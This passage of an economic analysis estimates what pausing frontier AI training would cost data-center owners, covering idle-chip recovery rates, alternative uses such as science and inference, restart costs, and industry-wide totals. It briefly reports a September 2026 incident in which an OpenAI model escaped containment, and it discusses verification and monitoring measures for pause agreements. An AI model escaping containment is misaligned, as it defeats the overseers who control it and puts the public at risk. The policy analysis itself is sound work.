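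The last column of the table is more hopeful. The extra cost of letting scientists use chips that would otherwise sit idle is mainly electricity. A year of this use would cost a little more than the US spends annually on the centers that run Frontier and Aurora, and would provide ten times Frontier's peak FP64 speed. The money would have to be new, because those centers can't give up their budgets, but a government that ordered a pause could afford it.

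Moving this capacity to science would help researchers a lot, but if the government paid only for electricity, the owner would recover 0% of its $660 million monthly fixed bill. If the owner donated the computing time and paid for the electricity too, the recovery rate would be about −7%, and leaving the machines off would be cheaper. To recover half of the fixed bill, the owner would need about $380 million a month from scientific users, which would use up the budget of the entire Department of Energy computing program in three months.

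These figures don't measure the value of the science. Suppose researchers use 1% of the campus for a month and find a treatment that saves society $1 billion. Society gains far more than the researchers' $6.6 million share of the fixed costs, but the owner recovers none of those costs unless someone pays for the computing time. A company might also pay well for computing that is worth little to anyone else.

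### The COVID-19 consortium

The closest precedent for quickly moving a lot of computing to science is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the White House, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and IBM set up in about a week in 2020. The President announced it on March 22, the first proposal arrived on March 24, and the first project started on March 26, according to its organizers' history, *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (2022).

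The founders avoided the usual delays by asking members to agree only to a short statement of intent and join at their own risk. Members took in proposals through NSF's existing system for allocating supercomputer time. Researchers could usually get onto a machine within a day or two of a project's approval. Fifty projects were active by May 15, according to NSF's *Partnerships at the Department of Energy*.

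The COVID-19 consortium's computing capacity grew faster than its workload. The founding members' machines had a combined speed of over 300 petaflops in March 2020. The total had risen to at least 485 petaflops by July, when Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020) counted more than 65 active projects. It later passed 600 petaflops, with about 50,000 GPUs. Over almost two years, the consortium supported a little more than 115 projects. The reference campus has ten times as many GPUs as the consortium had, and more than 30 times its peak FP64 speed.

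The 600 petaflops figure is the total capacity of the machines that researchers could apply to use. Nobody knows how much of it they used, because the organizers had no time to connect the members' systems to a common accounting system, an omission they list among their regrets.

Researchers paid nothing, and the consortium's members bore the costs. Taxpayers therefore paid for the national laboratories' share, and shareholders paid for the share of companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The consortium shows that companies will donate computing time in an emergency, but not that they can recover any of the cost. Similar donations continue. Partners have promised the Genesis Mission more than $800 million in computing, model access, expertise and cash, according to the Department of Energy (2026), and NSF counts more than 25 private partners in NAIRR. Even if the whole $800 million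 were computing, it would cover one campus's bill for only five weeks.

The consortium's projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products by the end of 2021, but the organizers describe the effect on the pandemic as mixed. Work closest to patients did worst, partly because those teams had less experience with supercomputers and partly because they had trouble getting patient data. The consortium could support only open, publishable research, which excluded much of the drug industry. In a training pause, that industry would be among the few scientific customers able to pay.

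The organizers proposed a permanent reserve, with agreements, data and software prepared in advance. A similar plan for a pause would help more than almost anything a lab could do after the pause began. OpenAI, for example, could agree now with a few hundred research teams on what they would run.

### Rendering, mining and ordinary cloud work

Film studios and designers use GPUs to render images, but they couldn't keep a training campus busy. Data-center accelerators lack the ray-tracing circuits in Nvidia's graphics cards, so rendering on them is expensive. The market is also too small. If an animated film took 200 million hours on ordinary processor cores, and one GPU did the work of 100 cores, the campus would finish the film in four hours.

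Cryptocurrency mining is an even worse fit. Bitcoin miners use chips built only for mining, which are far more efficient at it than GPUs. Ethereum, the largest currency mined with GPUs, ended mining in September 2022. The remaining GPU-mined currencies pay out a roughly fixed number of coins regardless of how many machines compete, so a newcomer mostly takes coins from other miners. If one of these currencies paid out $10 million a month and the campus did 90% of the mining, the campus would earn $9 million a month and spend around $49 million on electricity.

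Ordinary cloud work, such as websites, databases and office software, runs on general-purpose processors and leaves the GPUs idle. NVIDIA lists 2,592 Arm processor cores in each GB200 rack, or about 18 million across the campus. If the owner rented out half of them at two cents per core per hour, they would bring in about $130 million a month before running costs, which is a fifth of the fixed bill. The owner would actually get less, because the racks have little room for storage, many training sites are far from other data centers, and nine million extra cores would push the price down.

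## How the cost changes with the scope and length of a pause

The rules of a pause determine what other work a data center's owner may take on, and a long pause is likely to rule out more of that work than a short one. The length of the pause also affects which bills the owner can cut and how much the chips are worth when it ends.

### Which uses each kind of pause allows

A narrow pause, such as OpenAI's in August, leaves almost everything running. OpenAI's September pause was broader but applied only to internal development, so ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the newspaper 北京商报. Anthropic took a smaller step after its own security incidents. It paused nonessential training, froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, 北京商报 reports.

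A coordinated pause would probably limit the size of training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors stopping development until it is safe. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require official approval for those above 10^22. Companies could keep using existing models and building narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, such as three ordinary eight-GPU servers, would have to be in a monitored site.

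Small training runs could not easily fill a large campus under these rules. At a fifth of its stated peak speed, the reference campus would finish the largest permitted run, 10^24 calculations, in about 17 minutes. Keeping it busy would take about 2,600 such runs a month, and each would need approval. Some other proposals would allow larger runs. The four proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that include a ban set the threshold between 10^24 and 10^27 calculations, and a run of 10^27 would occupy the whole campus for about 12 days.

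Two of those proposals would also cap the speed of a single cluster, at 10^19 or 10^20 calculations a second. The campus has a stated peak of about 5 × 10^21, so its owner would have to divide it into at least 50 separate clusters, or 500 under the lower cap. Inference could continue, because it needs far fewer linked chips than training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could use this difference to block training but allow inference, by limiting the connections between groups of servers.

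A pause can exempt inference more easily than research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments would need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Even at the lowest rate, a limit of 10^24 calculations would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 after a year to have the same effect. Research limits would also rule out much of the work that occupied OpenAI's chips in August.

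A pause might also restrict inference. Scher and colleagues allow it because they assume that existing models can't cause a catastrophe or do much to automate AI research. That assumption is weaker than it was in 2025. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was making strong progress toward an automated researcher by March 2028. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

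If a model could automate research, inspectors might require data centers to run only older, approved models, which would bring in less revenue. Alternatively, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that software screen every prompt, tool call and answer for banned research, but some business customers would object to this.

A full shutdown is most likely where governments don't trust any of this monitoring. Barnett describes powering off the chips, with inspectors from rival countries checking that they are off, as a last resort that would make restraint much more expensive.

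| Use of the freed chips | One model class suspended | Coordinated pause | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Yes | Yes, perhaps with approved models only | No |
| Training other models | Yes | Below a size limit | No |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Unlikely in a long pause | No |
| Simulations and narrow scientific AI | Yes | Yes, with monitoring | No |
| Safety tests on the best models | Some | Only with an exemption | No |

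Each use that a pause rules out lowers the recovery rate, both because freed machines can no longer earn money from it and because more of them compete for the uses that remain. Suppose half the market's computing serves customers and the other half does research and training. If smaller experiments keep two thirds of the research and training half busy and the rest moves to inference, inference capacity rises by a third. At Lisk's price elasticity of 0.78, rents then fall by 31%, and a freed campus recovers 52% of its fixed bill if rents started at $1.94 an hour, or 195% if they started at $6.62. If the rules also ban the smaller experiments, inference capacity doubles, rents fall by 59%, and the campus recovers 28% or 113%, depending on the starting rent.

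### What changes with time

During a pause of hours or weeks, nearly all costs are fixed. Very short pauses may become routine. OpenAI's new procedures require staff to pause a training run if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If such a run used a tenth of the reference campus, pausing it would waste about $90,000 of fixed costs an hour.

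In a pause lasting months, a lab can end contracts that have short notice periods and postpone purchases. Postponing purchases matters a great deal because the industry is growing so fast. If a lab's capacity quadruples every year, as Anthropic's spending on computing has, it doubles in six months. A lab that kept accepting deliveries during a six-month pause would have an average bill 44% higher than its starting bill. Over a twelve-month pause, the average would be more than twice the starting bill.

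Accepting the deliveries would also make the pause less effective. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a lab whose computing power keeps growing while it waits, so it resumes with more than it had before and catches up.

The formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) implies that a six-month pause delays a milestone that was a year away by only about two months if computing power quadruples every year. The paper also cites warnings that computing power left unused during an agreement could cause very fast progress once the agreement ends. Canceling orders reduces both this risk and the lab's costs.

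A lab that pauses alone can lose much of its market within a few months. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked models sold through OpenRouter and found that a typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and three quarters within 20. Rivals' newer models took about four fifths of the lost share. In a coordinated pause, most of that loss would stop once the labs had released the models they had already finished. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so a lab would probably lose large corporate customers more slowly. The market was growing so fast that a typical frontier model still on sale after a year brought in about as much money as before.

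In a pause of a year or more, the aging of the chips matters most. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected second-hand prices for two older Nvidia chips. By March 2026, a V100 sold for $60, down 99.4% in almost eight years, and an A100 sold for $1,900, down 84.2% in almost six. The average annual decline was 48% for the V100 and 27% for the A100. Prices fell faster as the chips got older, which is consistent with each new generation making older chips less useful.

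Chips would therefore keep more of their value if a pause stopped companies from installing newer ones. In the extreme case, the reference campus's equipment would lose no value during a shutdown, and the owner could still use all of it later, losing only the return on its money. At 10% a year on $38 billion, that is $317 million a month, half of the usual $633 million capital cost. The actual cost would probably be closer to the full $633 million, because chip makers would keep improving their products for inference, and Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips rather than banning them.

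Idle costs also have an upper limit. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, but no owner would pay for idle chips that long. Once the existing machines wore out or became obsolete, owners would replace only those they needed for permitted work, so most of the waste would come in the first few years.

### Shutting down and starting again

Saving a partly trained model is cheap. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 32 terabytes. Storing a hundred saved copies would cost about $64,000 a month, at $20 per terabyte per month.

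But the saved model may not be worth much later. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next models normally loses 40–50% of its value a year, though it should lose less if rivals pause too. A lab may also decide, for safety reasons, not to continue a run. After the September incident, OpenAI planned a fresh run with more alignment work instead of resuming training the model involved, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the abandoned run had used a tenth of the reference campus for two weeks, repeating it would cost $33 million.

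The equipment needs more care than the data. The racks in the reference campus are liquid-cooled, and coolant that sits still for months can corrode metal or grow bacteria. Staff have to keep it circulating and treat it, or drain and dry the pipes. They also need to control humidity and test backup batteries. Leaving the servers on but idle costs about $8 million a month more in electricity than switching them off, or $96 million a year. A year of idling would be worth the cost if it saved 0.4% of the $24 billion of servers and networking from damage, but an order to power everything off would rule out this option.

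ASCI White, a US government supercomputer from the early 2000s, offers some evidence about restarting. It took four hours to reboot, according to *Failure Data Analysis of HPC Systems* (2013). When new, it ran for as little as five hours between failures, and it took two years to reach 40 hours. Some faulty processors passed the standard tests and failed only when they ran real programs. A restarted campus might therefore pass standard tests before it was ready for a large training run.

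GPUs fail often even in normal use. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analyzes two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large AI system, and projects that bigger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cope with failures.

Both studies describe machines in regular use, so they don't show how many parts would fail after a year without power. The repair costs below are assumptions, chosen to cover a wide range.

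| Restarting the reference campus after a year | Low, $ million | High, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing 1% or 5% of servers and networking | 240 | 1,200 |
| Repairing cooling and power systems (0.5% or 2% of the $14 billion cost of buildings and plant) | 70 | 280 |
| Running half empty during one or three months of testing | 330 | 990 |
| Replacing 100 or 400 site staff at $100,000 each | 10 | 40 |
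| Total | 650 | 2,510 |

Waiting for tests could cost as much as the repairs. An owner could reduce that cost by reopening the site in stages and renting out the first racks for inference.

### Three cases for the reference campus

In the first case, a lab suspends one class of model that uses a quarter of the campus for two weeks. The recovery rate is between 21% and 85%, based on OpenAI's August figures. Restarting costs $5 million if the freed chips lose one day, and about $40 million if the lab also has to repeat two weeks of training on a tenth of the campus.

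The second case is a six-month coordinated pause that frees the whole campus and allows inference. The low recovery rate is based on an assumed fall in rents by half from $1.94 an hour, and the high rate on a fall by half from $6.62. Both rates also include an assumed loss of half the owner's income in the first month, while engineers convert the site. Restarting costs $40 million if the campus loses two days, and $330 million if it runs half empty for two weeks and the lab repeats a month of training on a quarter of the campus.

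The third case is a twelve-month shutdown with no replacement income. The range for its fixed bill reflects different electricity contracts.

| | One model class, two weeks | Coordinated pause, six months | Full shutdown, twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bill, $ million a month | 165 | 660 | 656–699 |
| Recovery rate | 21% to 85% | 32% to 127% | 0% |
| Restart cost, $ million | 5–40 | 40–330 | 650–2,510 |
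| Unrecovered cost, $ million a month | 36 to 217 | −170 to 500 | 710 to 910 |
| Unrecovered cost of the whole pause | $16 million to $100 million | −$1.0 billion to $3.0 billion | $8.5 billion to $10.9 billion |

A negative cost means that the campus earns more than its fixed bill. The second case has a wide range because rents affect the result far more than any other input. If rents fell by 75% from $6.62, the campus would recover about 60% of its bill, leaving around $290 million a month unrecovered.

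Restart costs matter most in the shortest and longest pauses. They could make up 40% of the total cost of a two-week pause. In a shutdown they are large in absolute terms, but a year of fixed bills is still at least three times as large.

The shutdown costs at least $200 million a month more than the coordinated pause. Governments could therefore spend a lot on inspectors and monitoring equipment at each large campus and still save money, if these made them confident enough to allow inference.

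A shutdown would cost everyone else more than the owner's bill. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of how data centers get electricity, values lost computing by multiplying idle hours by the number of GPUs and the market rent. At $6.62 per GPU-hour, a year's shutdown of the reference campus would lose $29 billion of computing, about three quarters of what the campus cost. The method doesn't suit a shutdown of the whole industry, because rents for any machines still running would change too much.

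### Scaling up to the leading labs

Two labs' research budgets give a starting point for an industry-wide estimate of the second case. Anthropic spent $3.3 billion a month on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If about 70% of that went to research and training, as in the first half of the year, it spent about $2.3 billion a month on them. OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on research computing in 2025. If that amount tripled in 2026, in line with its total computing bill, the company now spends about $2 billion a month.

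Google, Meta and SpaceX also train large models, but their research spending is harder to estimate. If these three together spend between half and twice as much as OpenAI and Anthropic do, all five spend $6.5 billion to $13 billion a month. A coordinated pause might free between a quarter and three quarters of the capacity this pays for, depending on how many experiments it allowed. The freed capacity would cost between $1.6 billion and $9.7 billion a month, with a middle estimate of $4.3 billion.

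In the second case, the unrecovered cost ranged from nothing to about 76% of the fixed bill, and was 44% if rents fell by 75% from $6.62. Applying those shares gives an industry-wide cost of zero to $7.4 billion a month, with a middle estimate of about $2 billion. Over six months, the middle estimate comes to around $12 billion and the maximum to about $44 billion. The middle estimate would rise to $2.6 billion a month if the labs had rented all the freed machines at late-2026 prices and rents then halved.

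These figures assume that the labs stop adding training capacity when the pause begins. If they had to keep accepting deliveries at the recent pace, the middle estimate would rise to almost $3 billion a month. Heavily indebted owners could fail even if the industry's total losses were modest.

### A halt to construction is a different event

Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, warned in October 2026 that a moratorium on building data centers would put the United States into a recession, and said that much of the economy depended on this construction, according to Compute Forecast's *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Warns AI Data Center Halt Risks Recession* (2026). After the November elections he extended the warning to tighter AI regulation, but his argument was still about investment. He called a freeze on construction a mistake that would keep AI expensive, according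 to 凤凰网's *贝莱德CEO警告：若加强AI监管，美国经济或陷衰退* (2026).

A construction halt would affect much larger sums than a training pause. Analysts expect capital spending on AI to pass $1 trillion in 2027 (赵, *贝莱德CEO Larry Fink警告：AI基建已成美国经济支柱，暂停数据中心建设将触发衰退*). That is $83 billion a month, about 40 times the middle estimate for a coordinated training pause.

The two sums also measure different things. A training pause wastes machines that companies have already bought. If construction halts, companies keep the money they would have spent, but builders and equipment makers lose the work. US output would fall by less than the canceled spending, because many of the chips and other parts come from abroad.

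A training pause could slow construction if investors concluded that AI companies would need fewer data centers. Cutting 2027 plans by a tenth would reduce spending by more than $8 billion a month, about four times the middle estimate of the cost of idle machines. Halting construction but not training would help the owners of existing campuses.
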